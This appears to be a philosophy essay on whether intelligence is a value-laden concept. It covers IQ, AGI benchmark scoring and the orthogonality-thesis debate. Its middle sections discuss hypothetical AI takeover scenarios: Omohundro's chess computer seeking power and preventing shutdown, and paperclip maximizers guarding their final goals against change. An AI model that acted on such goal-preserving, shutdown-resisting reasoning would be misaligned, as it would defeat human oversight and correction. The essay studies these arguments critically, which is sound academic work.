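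An advantage of this method is that nobody has to decide that vocabulary deserves more weight than memory, and a racist and an egalitarian who analyse the same scores will get the same loadings. The method also provides a reason other than taste to exclude some tasks. According to an essay in the online journal Cato Unbound, tying shoelaces would make a bad IQ item because it is so simple that unintelligent people do it as well as intelligent ones. The psychologists Warne and Burningham recommend g partly because "statistical observation" fixes its boundaries, which could then be the same in every culture.

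But g summarizes whatever tests went into it, and psychologists have long worried that its nature might vary from one set of tests to another. Tests of navigation, haggling and tracking animals might also yield a common factor, but researchers would have to think those tests worth running to find out whether it was the same one. Researchers also disagree about the number, names and content of the broad abilities below g, such as working memory.

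Scores on different tasks can also change by different amounts over time. The Cato Unbound essay reports that Americans gained almost 18 IQ points on a well-known children's test between 1947 and 2002, but that the gains differed widely between its parts. How much more intelligent Americans became depends on how much each part matters.

Some psychologists doubt that g is a real thing. Eric Turkheimer, writing for Genetics and Human Agency, points out that the data fit both a model with g and some special abilities and a model with many correlated abilities and no g. He thinks the data give no strong reason to prefer either. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues add that factor analysis, the method used to find g, can show that a common cause is possible but can't rule out other causes. A defender could avoid these objections by treating g as shorthand for the fact that test scores correlate, but g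 would then explain nothing.

It is also unclear why g should be called "intelligence". Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, traces the problem to the first IQ test. Alfred Binet had to identify children in Paris who needed special classes, and he wanted the scores to agree with an outside standard such as teachers' assessments. Akbay draws on Ken Richardson, who called test construction "a reformatting exercise" that turns teachers' rankings into test scores. Akbay argues that the definition, measurement and explanation of intelligence came to depend on one another in a circle. If so, the tests still depend on teachers' opinions about which children were bright.

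A science can escape such a circle, as the study of temperature did. Early thermometers responded to pressure as well as heat, and physicists corrected them as their instruments and theories improved together. Akbay thinks intelligence research failed to do this because it never had a good theory of what the tests measure. This may be too harsh, because IQ also predicts how long people live, which does not depend on a teacher's opinion. But income may also predict lifespan, so a test that predicts lifespan does not necessarily measure intelligence.

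Someone who relies on g therefore has two options. They can define g purely by correlations, which makes it value-free but leaves no special reason to call it "intelligence" in the everyday sense. Or they can say that g is what people already meant by "intelligence", but then they have to show that it matches the abilities people prize, so their claim depends on people's values.

### Turning intelligence into a technical term

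Alexandrova and Fabian describe three things researchers can do with a thick concept: turn it into a technical term, make the value judgement themselves, or settle the judgement through a legitimate political process that includes the people affected. A technical term does not have to match everyday usage. Newton's concept of mass may not be what most people mean by "mass", but this does not matter, because the concept made so many discoveries possible. Bostrom's instrumental definition similarly treats intelligence as a technical term.

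Alexandrova and Fabian accept technical terms in highly theoretical work far from any application. They object to such terms in research close to policy and law, where they think scientists have a responsibility to anticipate misuse. By this standard, Bostrom may define intelligence as he likes when he makes a claim about possible agents, but people who publish scores for how close machines are to human intelligence have less freedom to define it.

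In an earlier paper, *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova calls an empirical claim about a cause or correlation "mixed" if the definition of at least one of its terms presupposes a value judgement. "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is mixed because any measure of well-being presupposes some view of what is good for people.

The philosopher Ernest Nagel wanted to take the value judgement out of such claims. He distinguished appraising, which means endorsing an ideal and judging things by it, from estimating how far something has the features of that ideal. A natural way to apply his proposal is to make the claim conditional. People can test the claim "If well-being is life satisfaction, long commutes lower well-being" whatever they think well-being is.

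Alexandrova objects that someone still has to choose what follows the "if", because there are too many theories of well-being to study them all. She also argues that value judgements recur throughout the research, for example when psychologists decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. The first objection applies to intelligence too, but the second applies less well, because once a tester has fixed the questions and answers, marking a logic puzzle requires no further judgement about what is good.

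She advises scientists to keep mixed claims but to follow three rules in handling them. Researchers should state the values that their measures presuppose. They should check whether the result holds under different values. If it doesn't, they should consult the people concerned, as Britain's Office for National Statistics did between 2010 and 2012 when it asked the public how to measure national well-being. The rules are meant to stop scientists from imposing their values on others, or from making value judgements without noticing.

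The advice to consult is the most disputed. *We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* argues that nobody has justified a basic premise of this approach, that researchers can add political legitimacy on top of ordinary measurement. Alexandrova's more recent work with Alessandra Basso, summarized in LSE's *Measurement requires compromises* (2026), stresses that the demands on a measure conflict and that researchers have to compromise case by case. The other two rules do not depend on the outcome of this dispute, and they are useful for judging measures of AI.

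### Definitions of artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues compare attempts to make this more precise. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nils Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the share of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar suggested asking a machine to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak's test is whether a machine can enter an average American home and make coffee. A trading program might pass Suleyman and Bhaskar's test but fail Wozniak's.

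Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that OpenAI's definition assumes that other kinds of work are less valuable. They are right that using pay to decide which work counts is a value judgement. It means the definition covers care work in a nursing home but not the same work done unpaid for a parent at home. But what people pay for a task is an ordinary fact. Whether a machine writes better advertisements than people do is also what Nagel calls an estimate, which even someone who thinks companies spend too much on advertising can check.

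The list also changes with prices. If machines made translation almost free, translation would have less economic value, so skill at it would count for less towards general intelligence, even though the skill had not changed. That would be a strange result for a definition of an ability, though it makes sense for someone mainly interested in how AI will affect the economy.

Other researchers have tried to be neutral. In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris and colleagues aim to provide a common language for comparing models. But they leave out physical tasks without explaining why, and they want benchmarks to include things that people value besides money. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues conclude that the paper's definition is less neutral than it first appears.

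### One score from ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to apply human intelligence testing to machines more directly. They define AGI as an AI system whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of factor analysis. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and those into narrower ones. They use ten broad abilities and weight each at 10%, so a score of 100% means AGI.

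| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

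Both models are now old, so the table is a better guide to the method than to current AI. One clear strength of the method, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out, is that an existing theory fixes the ten abilities in advance, so nobody can quietly drop the ones on which a favourite model does badly. But the paper distinguishes the theory's independent origin from the choices people made later for AI, including how to adapt and weight the tests.

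One such choice was which abilities to leave out. The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, had listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues excluded six physical or sensory ones. They want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". This is reasonable, but they don't apply it consistently. Their test of auditory processing includes whether the system's voice sounds natural, and their test of speed includes how accurately it moves a mouse pointer.

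*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but scores systems very differently. It gives half the weight to the average of four cognitive abilities and the other half to sensorimotor ability. A system with full marks on all four cognitive abilities but no ability to sense or move would score 0.5 out of 1. The psychological evidence behind both measures does not settle which weighting is right.

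Giving every ability equal weight is also a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on storing long-term memories. The system gets nine points towards AGI for its speed, but Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one area can make up for weakness in another.

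The table shows how much GPT-5's score depends on how the abilities are weighted and combined. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted double, GPT-5 would score 66% instead of 57%. If the three kinds of memory counted double instead, it would score 50%. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together instead of adding them, its overall score would be zero, because it scored zero on storing memories.

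We can apply Alexandrova's rule about checking results under different values by changing the weights on the ten abilities. GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 on all ten, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead. People who disagree about which abilities matter can agree on that ranking, but they have no reason to agree that GPT-5 was 57% of the way to AGI, because that number depends on the weights.

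Other research already uses the score. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* takes its list of abilities and its figures for a frontier model from Hendrycks and colleagues. Their decision to leave out physical abilities in 2025 therefore affected what a different paper could model in 2026, which is a small example of path dependence.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Researchers can also derive the weights from data, as they do with g. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts many benchmarks on a single scale, so that researchers can compare models tested on different benchmarks. They then don't have to decide how much mathematics is worth compared with hearing. But the scale still depends on which benchmarks go into it, and it would mostly measure coding and mathematics if most of them tested those skills.

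Developers know the popular AI benchmarks and can build models to do well on them. This matters less for IQ tests, because schools may teach to a test but nobody designs children to do well on one. If developers work on the same few benchmarks, scores on them may rise together because of this shared focus, even without a single underlying ability.

Many benchmarks have more ordinary faults. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks, and found that only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. This is a problem for construct validity, but it is not evidence that intelligence is a thick concept, because researchers could fix it without settling any ethical question. Similarly, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that Hendrycks and colleagues do not say whether a system passes if it performs well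 only when prompted, which they could resolve by adding a sentence.

### Whether choosing by values makes the result evaluative

An obvious reply to Anderson is that a result is not evaluative just because values guided the choice of what to study. A seismologist may study earthquakes because they kill people, but an earthquake's magnitude is still a physical quantity. The philosopher Susan Haack makes a related argument, according to class notes from Middlebury College. She argues that no valid argument leads from "this ought to be so" to "this is so", so value judgements cannot help show that a theory is true. Anderson answers that a theory must be significant as well as true, and that values help decide what is significant.

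This answer is a good defence of letting values into science, but anyone who gives it concedes much to the critic by accepting that the facts about how people or machines perform do not depend on anyone's values. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also accept this. They say that once researchers have chosen the tasks and standards, only considerations that bear on truth should decide the results.

Alexandrova similarly distinguishes values that influence what scientists study from value judgements that are part of a definition. Only the second kind makes a claim mixed. A scientist could study well-being for moral reasons and still define it without any value judgement. By this standard, most individual benchmark results are not mixed, since whether a model solved a geometry problem does not depend on whether geometry matters.

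Some results, however, depend partly on value judgements. Detecting toxic language requires a view about what is toxic. Hendrycks and colleagues define general knowledge partly as what is "important enough" for most educated people to have come across it. Their sample questions cover the Congress of Vienna, the American civil rights movement, and Greek and Roman sculpture. Well-educated people in Jakarta might choose different questions. A judgement about importance is part of this definition, not only a reason for studying the subject.

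The total score is a harder case. An earthquake's magnitude is a single quantity whether or not anyone cares about earthquakes. The ten abilities may belong together only because people care about all ten, which would satisfy Anderson's condition about interests and values for a thick concept. If psychologists showed that one underlying ability explains performance on all ten, the comparison with earthquakes would be much stronger. So whether the total is evaluative depends partly on whether something like g is real, which is a question for psychology rather than ethics.

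Even if the total is evaluative, it reflects the values of the people who designed the measure. The poisoner would probably do well on the test that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, which covers planning and understanding what other people think. None of the ten abilities it measures concerns her goals.

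## The view that intelligence includes judging which goals are worth having

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell thinks that a machine that ruined the world to complete a simple task would not be truly intelligent. She defended this view against the computer scientist Stuart Russell in a February 2021 Munk Debates podcast on whether the attempt to build true AI is a major existential risk, meaning one that could end the human species. According to a forum post, *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she argued that if people asked a general-purpose AI to do something simple and it burned up all the energy in the universe to do it, it would lack common sense that even humans have, so calling its intelligence superhuman would be a mistake. She had made a similar complaint about Russell's book *Human Compatible*, which warns about machines that pursue the wrong objectives. Her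 newspaper article *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (Mitchell, 2019) blamed such fears on "flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence".

Russell answered that powerful systems could pursue goals that help or harm people, and that it seems very hard to write everything we mean by "good" into one objective fixed in advance. The forum post concludes that by "intelligent" Russell meant able to influence the future flexibly in service of many goals, while Mitchell meant something close to friendly or helpful. Her usage may even be the more ordinary one, since many people would hesitate to call a corporation intelligent if it very effectively pursued a short-sighted goal.

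This diagnosis leaves out the part of Mitchell's argument that is about ability. She thinks a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean when our instructions are incomplete. That is plausible, and Russell could agree, but understanding what someone means is different from doing it. Her Quanta Magazine column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* describes an old computer with a command called DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean". If she typed something that produced an error, she could type DWIM, and the machine would try to work out what she had meant. It succeeded surprisingly often. DWIM was useful because it guessed what the user wanted and then helped. Fraudsters who register misspelled versions of a bank's web address also guess what people want, but they use the guess to rob them.

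A machine could therefore know that nobody wanted the universe burned, and burn it anyway. To rule this out, Mitchell needs to show that an intelligent machine would also recognize that the task was not worth burning the universe for, and would act accordingly. Müller and Cannon argue for something close to this.

### One word in two premises

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity as follows:

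1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon examine an argument for existential risk from AI that has two premises. The singularity claim is that AI may become superintelligent and escape our control, and the orthogonality thesis is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. People who argue for the singularity claim imagine an agent like us with more of what we have. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes an intellect that far surpasses humans "in virtually all domains of interest". Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, and it includes the ability to reflect on goals. They say the orthogonality thesis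 is about instrumental intelligence, which is the ability to achieve whatever goals an agent already has. An argument whose key word changes meaning between premises is invalid, even if each premise is true in its own sense.

Müller and Cannon's argument would work equally well if "intelligent" were a purely descriptive word. Replying that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence doesn't answer it, because the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only one part of what a superintelligent agent can do. To repair the argument they criticize, a defender has to use the same kind of intelligence in both premises.

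Suppose it is instrumental intelligence in both. Müller and Cannon grant that a superintelligent system of this kind is possible, but they doubt that it would be dangerous. AlphaZero plays board games better than any human and threatens nobody, because it has no information about the world beyond the board. In an example from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, a computer told to maximize its chess performance works out that it would do better with more computing power, a secure electricity supply and nobody able to switch it off. To work this out, it has to reason about the world outside the game. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can reason this broadly would not also ask whether chess is worth so much trouble.

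They illustrate this with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war.

The example of the general supports the other side, because she constantly revises her goals in order to win the war but never asks whether the war is worth fighting. Müller and Cannon also describe an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. He hasn't changed his final goals either, since he presumably cared more about the child than about chess before they started playing. Both consider how a narrow task serves a larger purpose, which is all Omohundro's chess computer would need to do to become dangerous.

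### Four possibilities for an agent that can reflect

The other repair is to use general intelligence in both premises. The defender then has to explain why a superintelligence would keep a bad goal when people can reconsider theirs. Müller and Cannon offer four possible explanations: the agent cannot reflect on its goals, it can but never does, it reflects on them but never revises them, or it revises them but does not act on the new ones. They reject all four because humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

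This shows that general intelligence and revising one's goals can go together, but not that they must. The orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible agent keeps its bad goal. Some humans, too, reflect at length and keep terrible goals.

Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, suggests two ways in which humans and machines might differ. One is that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which we don't revise. This is not very convincing, because people on hunger strike show that a drive can persist without controlling what a person does. He also suggests that humans and AI systems are very different, so intelligence and goals might be independent in machines even if they are not in us.

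The mathematician Olle Häggström, who worked on the promise-keeping example with Miller and Yampolskiy, replied to Müller and Cannon in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He goes through the four options one at a time.

| What the agent might do | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| Be unable to reflect on its goals | No, because this contradicts the definition of superintelligence |
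| Be able to reflect, but not do so | It would sometimes reflect on its final goal, but how often is an open question |
| Reflect, but never revise its final goal | Mostly right, except in special cases such as threats and bargains |
| Revise its goal, but not act on the new one | No, because an AI's goal is whatever it acts to achieve |

### The standard for comparing goals

Most of the disagreement is about whether the agent would revise its final goal. Häggström imagines a paperclip maximizer that has begun to wonder whether it would be better to preserve ecosystems. To decide, it needs a criterion for comparing the goals, and because it hasn't changed its goal yet, that criterion is still the number of paperclips. Keeping the goal would nearly always lead to more paperclips than switching, so the agent would nearly always keep it. For the same reason, Bostrom and Omohundro expect agents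 with almost any final goal to protect that goal from change.

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal, then pursue that."

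A paperclip maximizer could still change its goal if doing so would lead to more paperclips. In Häggström's example, a more powerful AI captures it, reads its goal from its source code and orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal.

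Häggström's standard assumes that an agent judges everything by its final goal, including whether to keep that goal. This is part of what is in dispute, because Müller and Cannon think a generally intelligent agent could do otherwise. His answer to Lindenfors also makes the assumption very hard to test. If a miser becomes a philanthropist, we could always say that he had wanted to hoard money only until he saw the point of giving it away, and we could explain any other apparent change of final goal in the same way. Häggström admits that his answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it takes for granted that stable final goals are possible.

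The circularity weakens his prediction that superintelligent agents would rarely change their goals. It weakens the orthogonality thesis less, because he needs only one coherent example to support it. His paperclip maximizer understands the question, knows what ecosystems are and why people value them, correctly predicts the result of each choice, and chooses the one that leads to more paperclips. There is no obvious contradiction in that. Anyone who says the machine would come to use a different standard has to explain where it would get that standard and why it would care about it.

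### Whether it is a mistake to abandon a goal

Some philosophers also criticize Häggström's mechanism without claiming that intelligent agents would find better goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) distinguish means-rationality (taking suitable means to one's ends) from ends-rationality (choosing one's ends for good reasons). People who expect a superintelligence to protect its goals usually assume only that it is means-rational. But Southan, Ward and Semler argue that by abandoning a goal, an agent does not fail to take the required means to any goal it has.

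One of their examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake whenever someone offers it to her. On Monday night she abandons this goal, and on Tuesday she declines when a friend offers her cake. She never fails at the goal while she has it, because nobody offers her cake on Monday and she no longer has the goal on Tuesday.

In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic objects that an agent can foresee losing its goal. Suppose Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she will lose this goal after the first day unless she presses a button. The critic argues that if she doesn't press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is passing up something necessary for it. Southan and his co-authors reply that this case is special because the means in question is keeping the goal itself. They argue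 that Marian can't fail at her goal by abandoning it, because while she has the goal she hasn't abandoned it, and once she has abandoned it, it is no longer hers.

Critics describe two kinds of agent that the argument might be about. Let V<sub>0</sub> be what the agent values now, V<sub>t</sub> what it will value at a later time t, and s<sub>t</sub> the state of the world at t.

- One kind of agent tries to maximize the expected sum of V<sub>0</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>) over all future times. It judges the whole future by what it values now, so it normally has a reason to protect its present goal.
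- The other kind tries to maximize the expected sum of V<sub>t</sub>(s<sub>t</sub>). It judges each moment by what it will value at that moment, so it doesn't mind its goal changing. But as one critic points out, it would want to rewrite itself immediately to have goals that are very easy to achieve.

Most human wants are like those of the first agent. If Marian wants the wall to be blue, she wants it to be blue on the second day, whatever she wants by then. If she didn't mind what colour it turned out, we would doubt that she had ever wanted it blue. Southan replied to critics that the argument is not about any particular formula and does not predict what an AI will do. He accepts that preserving a goal is usually instrumentally rational, and claims only that abandoning one is not irrational.

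Even if he is right, this does little to support Mitchell's position. If means-rationality allows a machine to stop caring about paperclips, it also allows the machine to stop caring about people, and it doesn't determine what the machine should value next. The argument removes a reason to expect goals to last, whether they are good or bad.

### What a superintelligent Go player could think

Müller and Cannon also imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, and list thoughts it might have. People who worry about AI readily suppose that it would realize it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They don't suppose it would realize that some things are more important than winning at Go, or that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery. It seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon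 to expect the first two thoughts but not the last two.

Häggström replies that a thought can be "accessible" to the Go player in two senses. The Go player may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may also be able to conclude that the thought is true. Because it is superintelligent, it can consider anything we can. But more intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach because they are false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. He applies this to the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. For an agent that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If killing everyone would leave the number of wins unchanged, its utility is zero, so the Go player is right to reject the claim.

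This answer changes the subject, because someone who says that keeping a promise is better than breaking it isn't talking about wins at Go. Häggström recognizes this and tries out meanings that don't depend on the player's goal. For instance, killing everyone would violate more of the Ten Commandments, or would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. He says the Go player could accept both statements and reply "so what". This second answer is better because the machine and its critics mean the same thing by their words and differ only in their goals.

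He also suggests that people may be more flexible about their goals than a paperclip maximizer, which knows exactly what it wants, because they are confused about their final goals and try out different ones until something suits them. His closest human comparison to the maximizer is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for heroin. But many addicts desperately wish they didn't want the drug, so addiction is a poor example of a mind that has a single goal and is content with it.

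### Moral facts that move anyone who knows them

Some philosophers think there is a meaning of "wrong" to which nobody could sincerely reply "so what". Häggström says this would save us from the paperclip maximizer only if there were objective moral truths (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and anyone who knew them would be moved to act on them. The last condition is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgement motivates. Häggström calls the combination of all three the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but gives it some probability, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk from AI without removing it.

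Dung cites a 2020 survey of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality. In it, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, 41% internalism, and 45% externalism, the view that someone can judge an act wrong and not be moved at all. If the two answers were unrelated, about 27% would hold both realism and internalism. Dung thinks realists are clearly more likely to be externalists, so the real figure is probably lower.

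Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument needs. Some say only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither. Others say that the motivation can be overridden, so a machine might feel some reluctance to kill people but have a stronger desire to make paperclips.

Dung nevertheless grants the strongest form of internalism and argues that it still wouldn't protect us. He considers amoralists, who understand morality well in theory but don't care about it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and feels no pull to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist, but they say the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements, because she uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them or lacks the relevant concepts. Internalism is a claim about what counts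 as a moral judgement, and it does not predict how anyone will behave. If a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist could conclude only that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

A realist could reply that a machine that can't genuinely judge that killing is wrong has missed a fact, and is less intelligent for it. Dung answers that its judgements lack only the power to motivate, which has nothing to do with its intelligence. This seems right if the machine can do everything else that goes with moral knowledge, such as predicting what good people will do, spotting bad arguments and settling hard cases as wisely as anyone. The realist can still refuse to call it fully intelligent, but then "intelligent", like the internalist's "judgement", applies only to agents with the right motives.

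Even if the Tall Order is true, people might not survive. Müller and Cannon concede that there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't endorse this conclusion. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about what would follow if the objectively true morality required maximizing pleasure. A machine that obeyed it would turn as much matter as possible into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second, and human brains are very inefficient at that. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would use almost all of the accessible universe for this purpose but leave the Milky Way to people.

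The truth could also lie between the Tall Order and the orthogonality thesis. Following a suggestion from Armstrong, Häggström pictures an agent's final goal as a point that can move as the agent reflects. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, and would always come to rest in the same place if the Tall Order is true. But there might be a moderate number of resting places, some much better for us than others, in which case developers would have to start an AI close enough to a good one. This seems at least as plausible as a single resting place, because people who reflect carefully on their values often settle on different ones.

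### Learning morality along with everything else

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2020) explores the idea of a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically. If this connection exists, removing ethical sensitivity from a highly intelligent system would seriously damage its ability to solve other problems.

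Some of his evidence comes from how children develop. Infants depend on other people for almost everything, so to predict their world they have to learn what other people want and believe. By nine months they can discern someone's goals from their behavior. They learn to see social situations from other people's points of view, and they watch how adults deal with others to decide whom to learn from. By the age of three or four, children will question an adult's rule if they think it is harmful or unfair.

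Other evidence comes from people who lack moral concern. Research shows that psychopaths have serious deficits in attention, impulse control and the ability to foresee bad outcomes, even for themselves, contrary to their popular image as cool and calculating. Railton grants that people with Machiavellian personalities can be intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. But someone who exploits a community that is good at gaining knowledge may not be able to build one. He expects self-driving cars that share their data to learn much more about driving safely than cars that each keep it for strategic advantage.

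Dung answers that the orthogonality thesis is about final goals, not about whether moral reasoning is independent of intelligence. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at writing ethics papers and working out what it ought to do, without having any motive to do it. He also points out that Railton's idea is strictly compatible with the thesis, because the idea concerns what normally happens, not what is possible.

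This is a good reply to the evidence about infants, because a con man also needs to know what other people want. But Railton's idea is partly about motivation, so Dung's distinction between understanding and caring does not refute it. Railton defines ethical sensitivity as a capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. He says that an artificial system could empathize without feelings if it modelled other people's goals well and gave those goals "intrinsic weight" in its decisions. An agent that gives your goals intrinsic weight cares about them, at least in the sense that matters here.

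The evidence for that part is thin. Poor impulse control might explain both psychopaths' bad planning and some of their bad behaviour, so their lack of concern for others may not be why they plan badly. The self-driving cars show that agents learn more when they cooperate, but agents can cooperate for any purpose. A thousand copies of a paperclip maximizer would share everything they learned because they would all have the same goal, and none would need to be fair to us.

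According to Dung, someone who wanted to undermine the orthogonality thesis would have to show that an agent needs certain final goals to have or learn certain problem-solving abilities. He leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems regardless of what its training rewarded. This is partly a question about trained AI models. If a system couldn't, Railton could be right about the systems people are likely to build.

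### Values as a filter on what to think about

In August 2026 Heylighen argued for a closer connection than Railton's, claiming that agents need values to think effectively at all. No agent can consider every possibility. A chess player has about 30 possible moves each turn, so a game of 60 turns could go in 30<sup>60</sup> ways, or about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer using a 10,000-word vocabulary could be written in 10<sup>2000</sup> ways. An intelligent agent therefore has to ignore almost everything and needs some way of telling what is relevant. The difficulty of doing this is known as the frame problem.

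Heylighen argues that living things use values to narrow down the possibilities they have to consider. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, and vision picks out dangers and opportunities while largely ignoring the background. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they rule out fatal actions before natural selection can eliminate the animal. Heylighen concludes that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden". He adds that a machine that judged every step by a single fixed goal would have far too many possibilities to consider, so a paperclip maximizer could never become intelligent enough to threaten us.

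The argument gives good reason to think intelligent agents need preferences about what to pay attention to. But Heylighen uses "values" for any systematic preferences, moral or not. A bat's ability to tell an insect from an obstacle counts as a vicarious selector. He also thinks natural selection promotes selfishness, and he explains wars, coups and poisonings by an evolved instinct for dominance. If evolution makes intelligence value-laden in this way, it will typically produce agents like the brilliant poisoner.

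Heylighen's objection to single goals is less convincing. AlphaZero's one overriding goal is to win, and it plays superhuman chess. It doesn't have to examine 10<sup>88</sup> games because it learned which moves are promising by playing against itself. Heylighen would answer that shortcuts learned on one kind of problem don't easily transfer to the open-ended world. He lists obstacles a paperclip maximizer would have to plan for, such as hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and says no agent could ever eliminate them all. That is true, but human manufacturers can't eliminate them all either, and they still make plenty of paperclips. A machine with the same goal would need many preferences about where to look and what to try first, but it could learn them from making paperclips.

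## Whether the praise in “intelligent” can be separated from the description

Most people are pleased to be called intelligent, even if they think intelligence has nothing to do with having good goals. Bostrom uses the word in a technical sense that keeps the description and leaves out the praise. Philosophers disagree about separability, the claim that this can be done with a thick concept, at least in principle. If "intelligent" is thick and separability is false, a definition without the praise may not pick out the same people as the everyday word. If it doesn't, the orthogonality thesis is about something other than what most of us call intelligence.

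### Splitting a thick concept into parts

Hare thought speakers could use a thick word without its evaluation. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he admitted that English rarely has a neutral word with the same meaning. But a speaker can say "rude" in a certain tone of voice, or put it in scare quotes, to show that she means only the description. Hare also thought the description in a thick word is more firmly attached than the evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with capitalists who start using "selfish" as a compliment. We would probably understand them, but not if they used it for generous acts. The same is true of "intelligent". If a politician sneers at intelligent people, voters know whom he means, but if he used the word for people who can't follow a simple argument, they would think he was being sarcastic.

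Philippa Foot argued against Hare that a purely factual statement can imply an evaluation. She thought that someone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude, and that to call it rude is to condemn it. One might similarly argue that because Ann learns quickly and solves hard problems, she is intelligent, and therefore good in some way.

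The usual reply to Foot uses words that many people object to, such as "lewd". Someone can agree that a dance is an overt sexual display and see nothing bad about it. So either the dance isn't lewd, or "lewd" does not strictly imply "bad". Foot had pointed out that a dried plum is still a prune even if somebody refuses to call it one. Similarly, Ann seems to be intelligent whether or not we like the word, so the doubtful step is from "intelligent" to "good".

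Simon Blackburn thinks we have to separate a thick concept's evaluation from its description to criticize it. When men call adult women cute, he says, they are reacting with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. To object to the admiration, we need to be able to say what they admire without admiring it ourselves. Critics of IQ testing do this when they describe what the tests reward and then ask whether it deserves so much respect. A defender of inseparability could answer that criticism needs only a rough description, which is available even if a complete one is not.

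Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka have worked out how one might separate the praise in a word from its description. In their analysis, calling a distribution "just" means saying that it is good and that it has certain features, which the word does not specify, that make any distribution with them good. Their analysis of "courageous" specifies more. A courageous act is good, and it involves accepting harm or the risk of harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm, which makes any such act good. This description contains another evaluation, because applying it requires a view about which goods are worth the risk.

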